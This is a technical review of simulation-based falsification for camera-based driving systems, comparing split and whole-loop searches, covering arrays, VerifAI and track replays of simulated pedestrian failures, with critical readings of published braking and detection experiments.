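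With three kinds of weather at once, the search stopped after an average of about 69 of the 729 tests. When Li and colleagues gave several methods the same number of tests, the guided search made 23 wrong predictions out of 9,120, against 87 for a gradually refined grid and 132 for random sampling. The map met the target of at most 5% error in each direction in 188 of 190 searches. It fell short in the other two, where the regions of failure were small. Only six combinations failed the requirement in one search and thirteen in the other, and the map missed one in each.

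The maps also differed greatly between detectors. YOLO11s had the highest F1 in clear weather, but in medium fog and the lowest light it was the only one of the three to fall below 0.65. Predicting one detector's results from another's map was wrong 34.5% of the time, so a tester has to repeat the search for each new network. The F1 scores are averages over thousands of photographs, so they vary smoothly enough to map from a few tests. But an average can stay above 0.65 while the detector misses the same car in every frame of one approach, so a falsifier would still have to search for individual scenes.

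Sorokin and Friedl search for individual scenes with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the scenes that have caused the most errors so far. They rendered pictures of a car's interior and asked vision-language models questions about them, such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt or whether there was a baby in the car. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each model failed, first for the genetic algorithm and then for random sampling. Questions about safety carry more weight, and a failure is serious if the wrong answers make up about a fifth of the total weight or more.

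| Model | Any wrong answer | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2; 71.7 | 10.5; 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0; 38.2 | 15.2; 1.5 |
| BMW prototype | 66.5; 37.2 | 20.8; 5.7 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7; 30.0 | 14.2; 2.3 |

The guided search clearly finds more failures, especially serious ones, but it is less clear that it finds more kinds of failure. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failures by similarity. When the models answered fixed questions, both methods reached at least 95% of the groups for every model. When the models wrote free descriptions instead, the guided search had an advantage, reaching 86% of the groups for Gemini-2.5-Flash against 24% for random sampling. A guided search is probably better for finding one dangerous scene, but evenly spaced points may do nearly as well for an overview of a network's weaknesses.

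Other recent searches vary the camera position or the lighting. Ma and colleagues trained a program to move the camera around an object until Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, performed badly. The program found failures even with common objects in simple surroundings. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a Bayesian search over the lighting for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The search ran 300 trials, the first 50 of them random, and took 13 to 14 hours for the longest set of simulated tasks, much longer than testing a network on single pictures.

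### Failures outside the cube

The search can find only failures that its parameters can express. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a self-driving car has to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. The falsifier found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange. It could find this failure only because the colour of that car was one of the search parameters.

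The desert-road cube has the same limitation, since it contains only one car and one background. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues also found blind spots in two detectors, towards the right of the road for SqueezeDet and on the far left for YOLO, but all 1,000 pictures showed a Honda Civic on the same country road. The blind spots may disappear with another car or background. Repeating a small search on several backgrounds would probably be more informative than sampling one background more densely.

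Searching quickly gets harder as parameters are added, and so does computing validity domains on a grid. The car-interior scenes of Sorokin and Friedl have about 8.7 million nominal combinations, not counting the luggage angle, and each search tested at most about 600 pictures. Li and colleagues vary at most three kinds of weather at a time. With nine levels each, adding a fourth would raise the number of combinations from 729 to 6,561.

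Low-discrepancy points also lose much of their advantage when a scene has many parameters. In a Halton sequence with eight parameters, the last two axes use the primes 17 and 19, and their first 16 pairs are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, which all lie on one straight line. Scrambling the digits or skipping the early points helps, but a thousand points are still too few to fill an eight-dimensional box. Dreossi and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each parameter affects the network's prediction or its confidence. A tester could then sample the influential parameters densely and fix the rest, at the risk of fixing one that matters only in combination with another.

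Some points in the cube also correspond to pictures that no camera would take. If brightness and position vary independently, a car pasted into a dark scene may keep its daylight reflections, and the network may fail because of the odd-looking edges rather than the darkness. Conditions on the parameters remove some of these scenes. For example, Li and colleagues never combine rain with falling snow, but they allow rain on snow-covered ground. It is harder to judge whether a rendered picture is realistic enough, and even a realistic picture that the network misreads is a counterexample only if it causes a crash in the full simulation.

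## The emergency-braking experiments of Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia

Dreossi and colleagues ran the procedure through to the full simulation for two cars. The first has a radar and a camera, like the example car, and they used both simplified models to test it. The second has only a camera, which it uses to detect cows.

### From a starting condition to a crash

The first car is a model in Simulink, a program for building simulations out of connected blocks. It has a four-speed automatic transmission and a braking system with four modes:

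- In safe mode, the car doesn't need to brake.
- In warning mode, the driver should brake.
- In braking mode, the driver has not reacted, and the system slows the car.
- In collision mitigation mode, a crash is unavoidable, and the system brakes fully to soften it.

The system chooses a mode using the car's speed, the obstacle's speed and distance, and the camera's output. It calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and a distance of 40 m, this is 3.6 seconds. The radar has a range of 30 m, the same as the example car's. If the camera detects an obstacle beyond that range, the system enters warning mode.

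The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero. The obstacle is a stationary car, and the search covers starting speeds from 0 to 40 mph and distances from 0 to 60 m. The pictures come from the desert-road cube, and the network is AlexNet. For a start at 25 mph and 40 m, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Breach simulates the two simplified models, and their results place this start in the region of uncertainty.
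2. The distance of 40 m becomes a depth of 0.2 in the cube.
3. At a brightness of 0.2, the map of AlexNet's mistakes shows misread pictures for sideways positions from 0.4 to 0.5, near the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues pick the scene (0.5, 0.2, 0.2).
4. Breach simulates the full system with that picture. The robustness is −24.60, so this is a counterexample.

Dreossi and colleagues chose the scene in step 3 themselves by looking at the map, although Algorithm 1 assigns that part of the work to the two programs. The table lists this run and the others they report for AlexNet.

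| Start | Scene (sideways position, depth, brightness) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | (0.5, 0.225, 0.2) | −23.86 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | (0.5, 0.28, 0.2) | −24.38 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | (1.0, 0.225, 0.2) | +9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | (0.0, 0.28, 0.2) | +12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | not given | +9.93 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | not given | +7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | not given | +7.67 |

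The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence in the study. They repeat two of the crashes with the same speed, distance and brightness, but with the obstacle at the side of the picture, where AlexNet should recognise it according to the map. Both cars stop in time. The sideways position seems to affect only the picture, since the braking model uses a single distance straight ahead, so the network's output must have determined whether the car stopped or crashed. The comparison would be less clear on a real road, because a car at the edge of the picture might be in another lane and require no braking.

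### Late or weak brakes

The crashes also depend on how the tested car brakes. A score of −24.60 means the car ended up 24.6 m beyond the obstacle, although the radar should have detected it from 30 m away. Stopping from 25 mph within 30 m requires an average deceleration of 2.1 m/s², about a third of the example car's. Even without a working camera, the example car would have avoided all three crashes, because it needs 16 m to stop from 25 mph and 23 m from 31 mph.

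The three cars that crashed travelled 64.6, 68.9 and 80.4 m. At its starting speed, each would have covered that distance in 5.7 to 5.8 seconds. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if the cars hardly braked and the simulations all ended at about the same time. In that case, the size of a negative score depends more on how long the simulation ran than on how severe the crash was.

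Even with perfect perception, the car crashes when it starts 4.88 m from the obstacle at 4 mph, although the example car would stop from that speed in 1.2 m.

An engineer who got these results should therefore examine the braking logic as well as the network. If the Simulink car braked like the example car, its region of uncertainty would begin at about 36 mph, so little of it would fall within a search that ends at 40 mph. The counterexamples are real failures of the simulated system, but better brakes might have removed them without any change to AlexNet.

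### Which mistakes were harmless?

Dreossi and colleagues present the last three runs in the table as candidates that turned out to be safe, and they call such cases "benign" misclassifications in a figure caption. The numbers suggest a different explanation, so these runs may not be good examples of perception errors that don't matter.

A car with a blind camera gets no warning until it is within radar range, so it gets there at roughly its starting speed. A car that starts at 25 mph should therefore have the same outcome from 40 m as from 45 m, but it crashed when it started from 40 m, and when it started from 45 m it stopped 7.67 m short. Similarly, the car at 28 mph stopped, while the one at 27 mph crashed.

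The safe scores follow a simple pattern when sorted by speed:

| Starting speed (mph) | 24 | 25 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 7.40 | 7.67 | 9.09 | 9.93 | 12.41 |

They rise steadily with speed, whatever the starting distance. The runs at 27 and 31 mph, in which the obstacle was moved to the side, fit the same curve as the three "benign" runs. The network most likely recognised the obstacle in all five. The definition of the region supports this. From any start in the region, the car crashes if its perception is always wrong, as it is when a single misread picture is used for the whole approach. A safe run from such a start therefore needs at least one correct output from the network.

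The isolated scene that Inception-v3, the other classifier, misread is a clearer example of a harmless error. It shows a car 4.88 m away, a distance at which the braking system ignores the camera. From there, the approaching car crashes at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with perfect perception.

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* includes two pictures that Inception-v3 misclassified. One shows a car too far away to be a hazard, and the other shows a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough to "potentially cause a violation". If the second picture is the scene at 4.88 m, that description conflicts with the simulation, and the simulation is the better evidence.

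### A car that looks for cows

The second study uses a driving simulator that the online school Udacity released for teaching cars to steer. Dreossi and colleagues modified it to focus on braking. The car follows a fixed path, and a small neural network labels each camera image "cow" or "not cow". If the label is "cow", the car brakes until it stops.

The network has eight layers and takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 road images, trained the network on 800 of them and validated it on the other 200. It was 95% accurate on the validation images, so it made about ten mistakes. With so few validation images, its true accuracy on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

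The search varied three scene parameters: the cow's sideways position (up to 4 m either way), the direction it faced and the strength of the red in the image. Both sampling methods found the same cluster of misread scenes in one corner of this parameter space. Dreossi and colleagues then simulated drives with some of the misread scenes, and most of the drives ended in a collision. They don't say how many drives they ran or how many were safe.

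A drive with a misread image could have ended safely in at least two ways. The network may have recognised the cow in later images, as the car came closer. Or the car may have passed the cow without braking, since a cow standing 4 m to the side is well clear of an ordinary car's path. Counting the drives that ended in each of these ways would have shown how well a misread image predicts a crash.

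This study doesn't use the perfect-perception and always-wrong models. They would have been less useful here because the car has no radar as a backup. If the camera never reports the cow, the car hits any cow in its path at any speed, so the region of uncertainty would include nearly every starting condition that is safe with perfect perception. The two models could still have excluded starting conditions where the cow is outside the car's path or too close to avoid even with perfect perception.

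The cow study is more realistic than the Simulink study in one respect. Its simulator produces a new image as the car moves, so the network has to fail repeatedly before the car crashes.

However, the formal requirement is flawed because it only requires the distance between the car's position and the cow's to stay above zero. This distance is never negative, so even the worst crash would score zero. If the positions mark the centres of the two bodies, a crash may score above zero, because the bodies touch while their centres are still a metre or more apart. Requiring a minimum distance based on the sizes of the car and the cow would fix this.

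### No comparison with an undivided search

Dreossi and colleagues argue that splitting the problem produces small sets of inputs in which counterexamples are easier to find. This is plausible, and the earlier calculation for the example car suggests that the saving could be large when failures are rare. But they report no running times, numbers of simulations or searches of the undivided system, so their published experiments don't measure a speed-up.

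Such a comparison was possible. When a picture depends on three scene parameters, one of them the distance, Breach could have searched the full Simulink model over just four numbers. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) applied falsification to a whole driving system, including its neural network, before the journal version of the braking study appeared.

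*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of a related division. It combines two simulators. The first needs less computation and gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, much like the perfect-perception model. The second is more detailed and also simulates the software's sensors. A classifier predicts whether the two simulators would agree on whether a scenario ends in failure. If it is confident that they would, the scenario runs in the first simulator, and otherwise in the second.

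Sorokin and colleagues tested this on three driving scenarios, one of which required a car to brake for a pedestrian. Each method had the same time limit (three hours per search for the braking scenario) and six searches per scenario. On average, the combined method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gain, so the classifier's predictions contributed to it. These results support reserving the detailed simulator for cases where perception could change the outcome. They are weaker evidence for the split in the braking study, because Sorokin and colleagues never test a network separately on pictures.

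How a comparison counts effort also matters. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) divides long driving scenarios into short pieces to estimate how often a system meets its requirements. With equal simulation budgets, the average error was almost the same with the division (0.038) as without it (0.039). The division was still worthwhile because a tester could reuse the pieces in other scenarios, much as one can reuse validity domains for a new network.

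### Pictures, distances and old networks

The experiments don't test the hand-set link between pictures and distances. A picture at depth 0.2 looks like a car 40 m away only if the generator draws the car at the right size. A car 1.8 m wide spans 2.6 degrees of the camera's view at 40 m and 1.7 degrees at 60 m. If the generator pasted the car in at the smaller size, the picture AlexNet got wrong would show a car 60 m away, and AlexNet might recognise the same car at 40 m.

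The Simulink study also uses a single picture for the car's whole approach to the obstacle. Starting at 31 mph and 56 m from the obstacle, the car takes 1.9 seconds to come within radar range. At ten images a second, the network would have to miss the obstacle about 19 times in a row, but the simulation assumes all 19 misses from one picture. The assumption may well be right, because AlexNet's mistakes formed a cluster in the middle of the road. Generating the other pictures and running AlexNet on them would have tested it with little effort.

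The networks are out of date. AlexNet dates from 2012, and both it and Inception-v3 were trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, not to locate obstacles on a road. We can therefore infer little about the detectors in current cars from AlexNet's difficulty with cars in the middle of the road. The sample is also small, with three reported crashes, all at the same sideways position and brightness. These crashes are enough to falsify the requirement, but not to estimate how often the car would fail.

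### What a repetition would need today

Dreossi and colleagues published their code, so a new study could start from the original models, but it would need a modern detector and a new image at every step. Updating the image this often is no longer unusual. The 2025 braking benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026) redraws the camera view at each control step, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a network that estimates the distance from each frame.

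The braking system in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) also combines information from several images. It runs a detector ten times a second and estimates how far away each obstacle is by using the point where the bottom of its bounding box meets the road. It then calculates the closing speed from up to a second of these distances. This calculation needs at least six measurements in a row and starts again after a missed detection.

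This rule allows a failure that the 2019 experiments could not represent. If the detector missed every sixth image, the system would never collect more than five measurements in a row, so the brakes would never engage. An ML analyser that tested the images one at a time would find the detector correct in 83% of them.

Hiratsuka and colleagues tested their system in 150 simulated scenes, with two runs of each. Adding emergency braking reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. They tuned the thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller in other scenes. In the first set of runs, braking also increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car from 15 to 25, and three scenes that had gone perfectly without it ended in an at-fault collision.

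The original experiments required only that the car avoid a collision, so they could not have revealed needless braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) separately counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions on 155 simulated routes, each with three versions of the traffic. The same counts would suit a new version of the Simulink study.

Real cars would add further difficulties. Dreossi and colleagues expect that analysing systems that merge data from cameras, radar and lidar will take far more computing power than their single desktop computer has.

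The missing comparison would be easier to add. One search would use the split, and another would vary speed, distance, sideways position and brightness together in the full system. Both should have the same total computing time, including time spent on the simplified models and the pictures, and each should run many times with different random seeds. The comparison should count the distinct crashes that correct perception would have prevented, since an undivided search could otherwise score well by finding cases where the car starts too close to stop.

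## Searching the whole loop without splitting it

An undivided search simulates the whole loop in every run, with no separate stage for simplified cars or single pictures. The simulator moves the car, draws the image its camera would record and passes it to the network. The controller acts on the network's output before the simulator draws the next image. For the braking car, the falsifier would vary speed, distance, sideways position and brightness together, and brightness could affect the score only by changing how the car drives.

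Tuncali and colleagues built a system of this kind, Sim-ATAV, as an add-on to the falsifier S-TaLiRo. Its simulated car detects other road users with SqueezeDet, a small neural network trained first on real photographs and then on images from the simulator.

### Mistakes that the car corrects

The main argument for searching the whole loop is that feedback makes many perception errors harmless, so a list of misread pictures may include few that matter. In a 2018 experiment by Tuncali and colleagues, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered away in time. With all colours and vehicle models fixed, the search then varied only two starting positions and a pedestrian's walking speed, and found a run in which the same kind of detection failure ended in a rear-end collision. A test on single pictures would have recorded a missed vehicle in both runs.

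The argument is stronger for a car with several sensors. Sim-ATAV's car combines camera, radar and lidar data using simple rules. The software takes an object's type only from the camera if the camera recognises the object, and its position only from the radar or lidar if either locates it. A camera that places a pedestrian 10 m too far away therefore does no harm while the lidar is working, and an ML analyser that searched for such errors would mostly find ones that don't affect how the car drives.

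Feedback can also make errors worse, as it did for the car that restarted its tracking whenever the camera's label changed. Searching the whole loop can find such failures because it doesn't assume which pattern of errors is most dangerous.

The drawback is that each run is slow. Sim-ATAV took about 40 seconds per run in one scenario and two minutes or more in others, and some simulators need up to half an hour. In the earlier example of a rare failure, a random search of the whole loop needed about 1,800 runs on average, which would take 20 hours at 40 seconds each. Splitting the loop required about 500 pictures and one full run. The network reads the scene correctly in nearly all of the 1,800 runs, so those runs provide no information about its mistakes. Sorokin and colleagues also observe that search-based testing uses most of its budget on scenarios that turn out not to be critical.

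### Covering arrays

One way to reduce the number of runs is to choose the first ones well. A covering array of strength t is a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any t parameters appears at least once. Four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but these nine tests contain all 54 pairs of values:

| Test | Colour | Obstacle | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
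| 1 | white | car | noon | dry |
| 2 | white | van | dusk | fog |
| 3 | white | lorry | night | rain |
| 4 | red | car | dusk | rain |
| 5 | red | van | night | dry |
| 6 | red | lorry | noon | fog |
| 7 | black | car | night | fog |
| 8 | black | van | noon | rain |
| 9 | black | lorry | dusk | dry |

If the network misses white vehicles in fog, test 2 includes one. If it misses only white vans at night, none of the tests will show this, because the only white van appears at dusk. The nine tests contain a third of the possible triples.

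Combinations of features matter because detection networks can fail in ways that no single feature explains. Tuncali and colleagues show that SqueezeDet detects both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers are white instead, it misses the car. With a different model of white car in the same place, it detects the car but misses the pedestrian.

In a full simulation, the combination also includes speed. If test 2 starts at 15 m/s, the braking car stops using its radar alone, and a network that can't detect white vehicles in fog passes the test. A crash requires a white vehicle, fog and a speed at which the camera matters, so testing every pair of values doesn't guarantee finding a crash. A tester should use a higher strength for the parameters that determine whether an error has consequences.

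### Two stages on a street with parked cars

Sim-ATAV starts with a covering array, then applies simulated annealing to the runs that came closest to failing. In its pedestrian scenario, a car that relies only on its camera drives past a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian steps out in front of one of them. The search varies the car's speed and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed, the model of the nearest parked car, and the colours of that parked car and the pedestrian's clothes.

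The array contained every triple of values for the two speeds, the lane position and the car model, and every pair for the remaining parameters. This took 195 tests and 2 hours 10 minutes to run. Tuncali and colleagues scored the same 195 runs against three of their requirements, then used annealing for up to 300 more runs per requirement.

| Requirement | Violations in the array | Further violations from annealing | Time for annealing |
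|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no collision | 67 | 5 | 3 h 33 min |
| R2, timely detection | 65 | 8 | 3 h 35 min |
| R4, no sensor fault followed by a collision | 67 | 12 | 3 h 34 min |

Annealing, the second stage, was an inefficient way to collect failures. It took between 18 and 43 minutes per violation, while the array tests found one about every two minutes. A third of the array tests failed, so 300 more of them might have produced about 100 further collisions.

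The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, though. For R1, annealing started from seven near misses and found five collisions, so it seems to have moved on to a new near miss after each collision. If so, most of the near misses it tried were close to a real failure. An engineer can learn more from this than from yet another collision, because it shows how small a change turns a safe run into a crash.

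The 2018 experiment is better evidence for the second stage because it compared three methods. Its scenario had 16 parameters, with about 31 billion combinations after the continuous ones were rounded to a few levels. An array of 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of parameter values. Ordinary collisions were easy to find, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for "glancing" cases, in which the car only just hits or misses something, by minimising the absolute value of the robustness. Each method had 20 trials of 200 runs. On average, the array followed by random sampling got closer to zero than random sampling alone, and the array followed by annealing got closest. Annealing therefore helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, but the experiment doesn't show that it finds more crashes.

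In the table, R1 and R4 are each violated in 67 of the same 195 runs. Every run that violates R4 also violates R1, so these must be the same 67 runs. In each crash, the camera had missed or misplaced an object shortly beforehand. Some of the crashes might have happened even with a perfect camera, because Tuncali and colleagues chose the speeds partly to make braking difficult. Replaying all 67 runs with perfect perception would take about 45 minutes and would settle the question.

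### A red light and three sensors

In the intersection scenario, the car turns left while an oncoming car runs a red light. The car used its camera, radar and lidar together. The search varied a dozen speeds, distances and positions, using annealing without a covering array, and found a violation of R4 after 58 runs and just over two hours. The software had misjudged the oncoming car's position, so it did not at first predict that the two cars' paths would cross. It predicted the collision and braked too late.

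An ML analyser would have had difficulty finding this failure because no single picture contains it. The failure depends on how data from three sensors combine and how the software extrapolates a path from them over time. However, the figure of 58 comes from one run of a randomised search, and another run might take far longer.

A third search looked for needless braking when two cars turn left from opposite directions. It took 232 runs and 9 hours 40 minutes to find a violation of R5, which a search for collisions alone would not have counted. In that run, the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although a simple prediction from the true positions never put the two cars within half a metre of each other.

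### VerifAI and interchangeable search methods

VerifAI, a toolkit Dreossi and colleagues released in 2019, lets the user change the search method without rebuilding the rest. The user describes the possible scenes, often in the language Scenic. A sampler picks one, a simulator runs it, and a monitor scores the resulting trace. Passive samplers, such as uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore the scores. Active samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scene, through cross-entropy or Bayesian optimisation. The monitor accepts formulas in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, or any scoring program the user writes.

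VerifAI stores the failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each scene feature. The user can look for recurring values, such as one colour in most rows, or use the table to direct the sampler towards similar scenes.

The example of the orange car behind the traffic cones shows why it can help to vary everything at once. The network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 m. The search varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. Because the network missed the cones, the car changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car. Whether a late lane change causes a crash also depends on speed and reaction time, which are not visible in an image.

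Dreossi and Seshia, who had proposed the split two years earlier, also co-wrote VerifAI, so they evidently saw a use for both approaches. They report that active samplers found such scenes efficiently but give no figures for passive samplers on the same task.

### Several ranked requirements at once

A car that swerves onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a cyclist breaks one rule to obey a more important one. Searching for violations of each rule separately would not distinguish this from careless drifting across the line. *ScenicRules*, from February 2026, instead ranks 19 rules, from collisions at the top to passenger comfort at the bottom, and combines them into one error value.

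Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, so breaking one rule always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it. Suppose there are four rules, with "no collision" first, another rule second, and the clearances on the left and right tied for last. Their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that ends in a collision and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9, while a run that breaks every rule except "no collision" scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

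The benchmark's ranking agreed with the majority of people on which of two recorded drives was preferable in about 81% of cases. The median person in the preference dataset agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so the ranking does almost as well as a typical person.

The error value depends on which rules a run breaks but not by how much, so it has plateaus like those of a score based on yes-or-no labels. The search uses a multi-armed bandit, which gives more trials to the options that have done well so far while still trying the others occasionally. The tests covered 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on crash reports from California, with 30 runs each. The two drivers were a planner following a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule, then the average error value on a scale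 from 0 to 1.

| Scenarios | Planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6%; 0.127 | 96.9%; 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4%; 0.124 | 97.7%; 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 99.3%; 0.470 | 96.5%; 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0%; 0.265 | 92.7%; 0.105 |

The percentages are not very informative, because breaking any one of the 19 rules counts as a violation. In common traffic without pedestrians, the learned policy broke a rule much more often than the planner, but its average error was almost the same, so many of its extra violations must have been minor. In the near-accidents, the planner's average error was about twice as high or more. A search that counted only violations would have missed that difference.

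These results concern driving decisions more than vision. For a car with a camera, a tester could add rules such as R2 and rank them below the collision rules, so that a late detection counts as a violation but never outweighs a crash. *ScenicRules* gives no results for random sampling, so it is unclear how much the bandit helped.

That comparison would be worth making, because guided searches don't always beat random testing. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning combined with a search for several objectives outperformed random testing of a driving system. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* and found no advantage. They then redesigned the learning program, which had divided continuous quantities such as distance into coarse steps, and the new version outperformed random testing.

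### Do errors on stored images predict failures in a drive?

The split relies on image tests to find the scenes worth simulating. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq and colleagues measured how well such tests predict failures for three networks that steer a car from camera images. In each of 90 simulated scenarios, they tested the network offline, on stored images with known steering angles, and online, with the network steering the car. A network failed offline if its average steering error was at least 2.5 degrees, and online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

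| Network | Scenarios failed online | Of these, also failed offline | Failed offline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 1 |

Scenarios that failed offline almost always failed online too. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and the car would have strayed farther on a longer road. But testing on stored images revealed only 74 of the 224 online failures. In one scenario, the network's error never exceeded one degree, yet the car ended up over 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

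This supports searching the whole loop, but for a different reason from the one Tuncali and colleagues give. They expect picture tests to flag errors that feedback would correct. For the steering networks, picture tests instead missed failures, because small errors accumulated through feedback. An ML analyser that looked for large steering errors would return few false positives but miss most of the failures.

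The way Haq and colleagues measured offline error may account for part of the gap. They averaged it over the whole drive, so a long straight stretch could hide large errors just before the car left its lane. The stored images also came from a drive in which the simulator chose the steering angles, so they didn't show the road from the positions a drifting car would reach. An offline test on images from the last few seconds before each failure would probably agree with the online result more often. But the tester would need the online drive to get those images, so the offline test couldn't replace the online one.

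Haq and colleagues also used features such as the weather and road type to try to predict when the two tests would agree. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy, so they could not identify scenarios where the offline test was enough. One rule did predict disagreement well. For Autumn, the tests disagreed on about 95% of curved roads, so a tester with limited time could send those roads straight to the full simulation.

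*Mind the Gap!* (2021) also rejects offline error as a guide to driving performance, on the grounds that nobody can trace in advance how small prediction errors lead to a failure. This argument applies best to networks that steer. For the braking car, the sequence of errors leading to a crash is short enough to work out by hand, since a crash from an initial speed of 18 m/s and distance of 50 m requires eight consecutive misses.

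### Choosing the split, the whole loop or a mixture

The time needed to search the whole loop depends as much on how often the network errs as on how long each run takes. Camera errors can cause a crash from 27.4% of the braking car's starting conditions. If the network misreads one scene in 500, a random search at 40 seconds per run takes about 20 hours. If it misreads one in five, the search takes about 18 runs, or 12 minutes, which is less time than setting up the simplified models would take. Whole-loop testing therefore suits an early prototype, and splitting the loop becomes more useful as the network's errors become rarer.

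| | Favours the split | Favours the whole loop | Favours a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a full run | minutes or more | seconds | minutes, with a much faster simple simulator available |
| Scene parameters | few, and most affect either the picture or the motion | many, or most affect both | many, but the outcome rarely depends on perception |
| Network output | a label, or a distance with a known tolerance | steering commands, or boxes that feed a tracker | labels or distances that matter only when errors last |
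| Sensors | a camera, perhaps with a simple backup | camera, radar and lidar merged by software | merged sensors that the simple simulator can replace with true positions |

The second row depends on whether the parameters that affect the picture can be separated from those that affect the motion. For the braking car, brightness changes only the picture and speed changes only the motion, so the two searches share little except the distance. A pedestrian's path affects both what the camera sees and whether a collision can happen, so separating the searches saves much less. Covering arrays also work well with many parameters, as the 47 tests for 16 parameters show, whereas the grids used for validity domains quickly become too large.

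In the best-tested mixture, by Sorokin and colleagues, a classifier chooses the simulator for each scenario. It sends doubtful scenarios to the detailed simulator because the search misses a real failure if the simple simulator wrongly reports a safe run. A wrongly reported crash only wastes some time. On average, the mixture used 31% fewer detailed runs than the detailed simulator alone and found 1.6 times as many confirmed failures as a search with a surrogate.

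The classifier learns from scenarios run in both simulators. In the braking scenario, only the detailed simulator uses the real perception software, while the simple one assumes perfect perception. The mixture therefore needs no always-wrong model and avoids that model's blind spots. But unlike with validity domains, the tester may have to repeat the paired runs for each version of the network, because a new version can change where the simulators disagree.

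The time a mixture saves depends on how fast the simple simulator is. In the braking scenario that Sorokin and colleagues tested, it was only 1.8 times as fast as the detailed one. The gap can be much larger when the simple model includes only what is needed to check one requirement. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), a reduced drone model took under half a second per run, while the full simulation took more than 24 seconds.

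A tester could also combine the split with Sim-ATAV's second stage by using the scenes the ML analyser finds as starting points for annealing in the full loop. The picture tests would supply rare scenes that a covering array might miss, and the annealing would vary the speed and timing until the error caused a crash or proved hard to turn into one. This would suit a braking car with a tracker, because a misread picture is a useful clue, but only a full run can show whether the error lasts long enough to matter.

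## Judging whether a simulated failure is realistic and how often it would occur

A crash in a simulator shows that the simulated car can fail. Whether the real car needs changing depends on whether a similar crash could happen on a road, and how often. Simulated images, tyres and pedestrians all differ from real ones, and engineers call the combined difference the sim-to-real gap.

### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

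The most direct check is to repeat the simulated run with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a self-driving Lincoln at a Californian test site whose streets they had copied into a simulator. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. They varied the pedestrian's delay before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian were required to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

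About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the requirement. Most failures formed one cluster when plotted by delay and walking distance. Others, at long delays, were harder to reproduce with the track equipment, so Fremont and colleagues left them out. They picked seven cases and ran each on the track two to five times, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
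|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs based on simulated failures, 62.5% were unsafe, and 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were safe. If the simulated result had no bearing on the real one, at least five of the six unsafe runs would be ones based on simulated failures only about 1% of the time. This is decent evidence that the simulator picked out the right cases, although the calculation treats repeated runs of one case as independent. The percentages are imprecise. With only eight runs based on simulated failures, the true share of unsafe ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, and all eight runs come from two cases at one junction.

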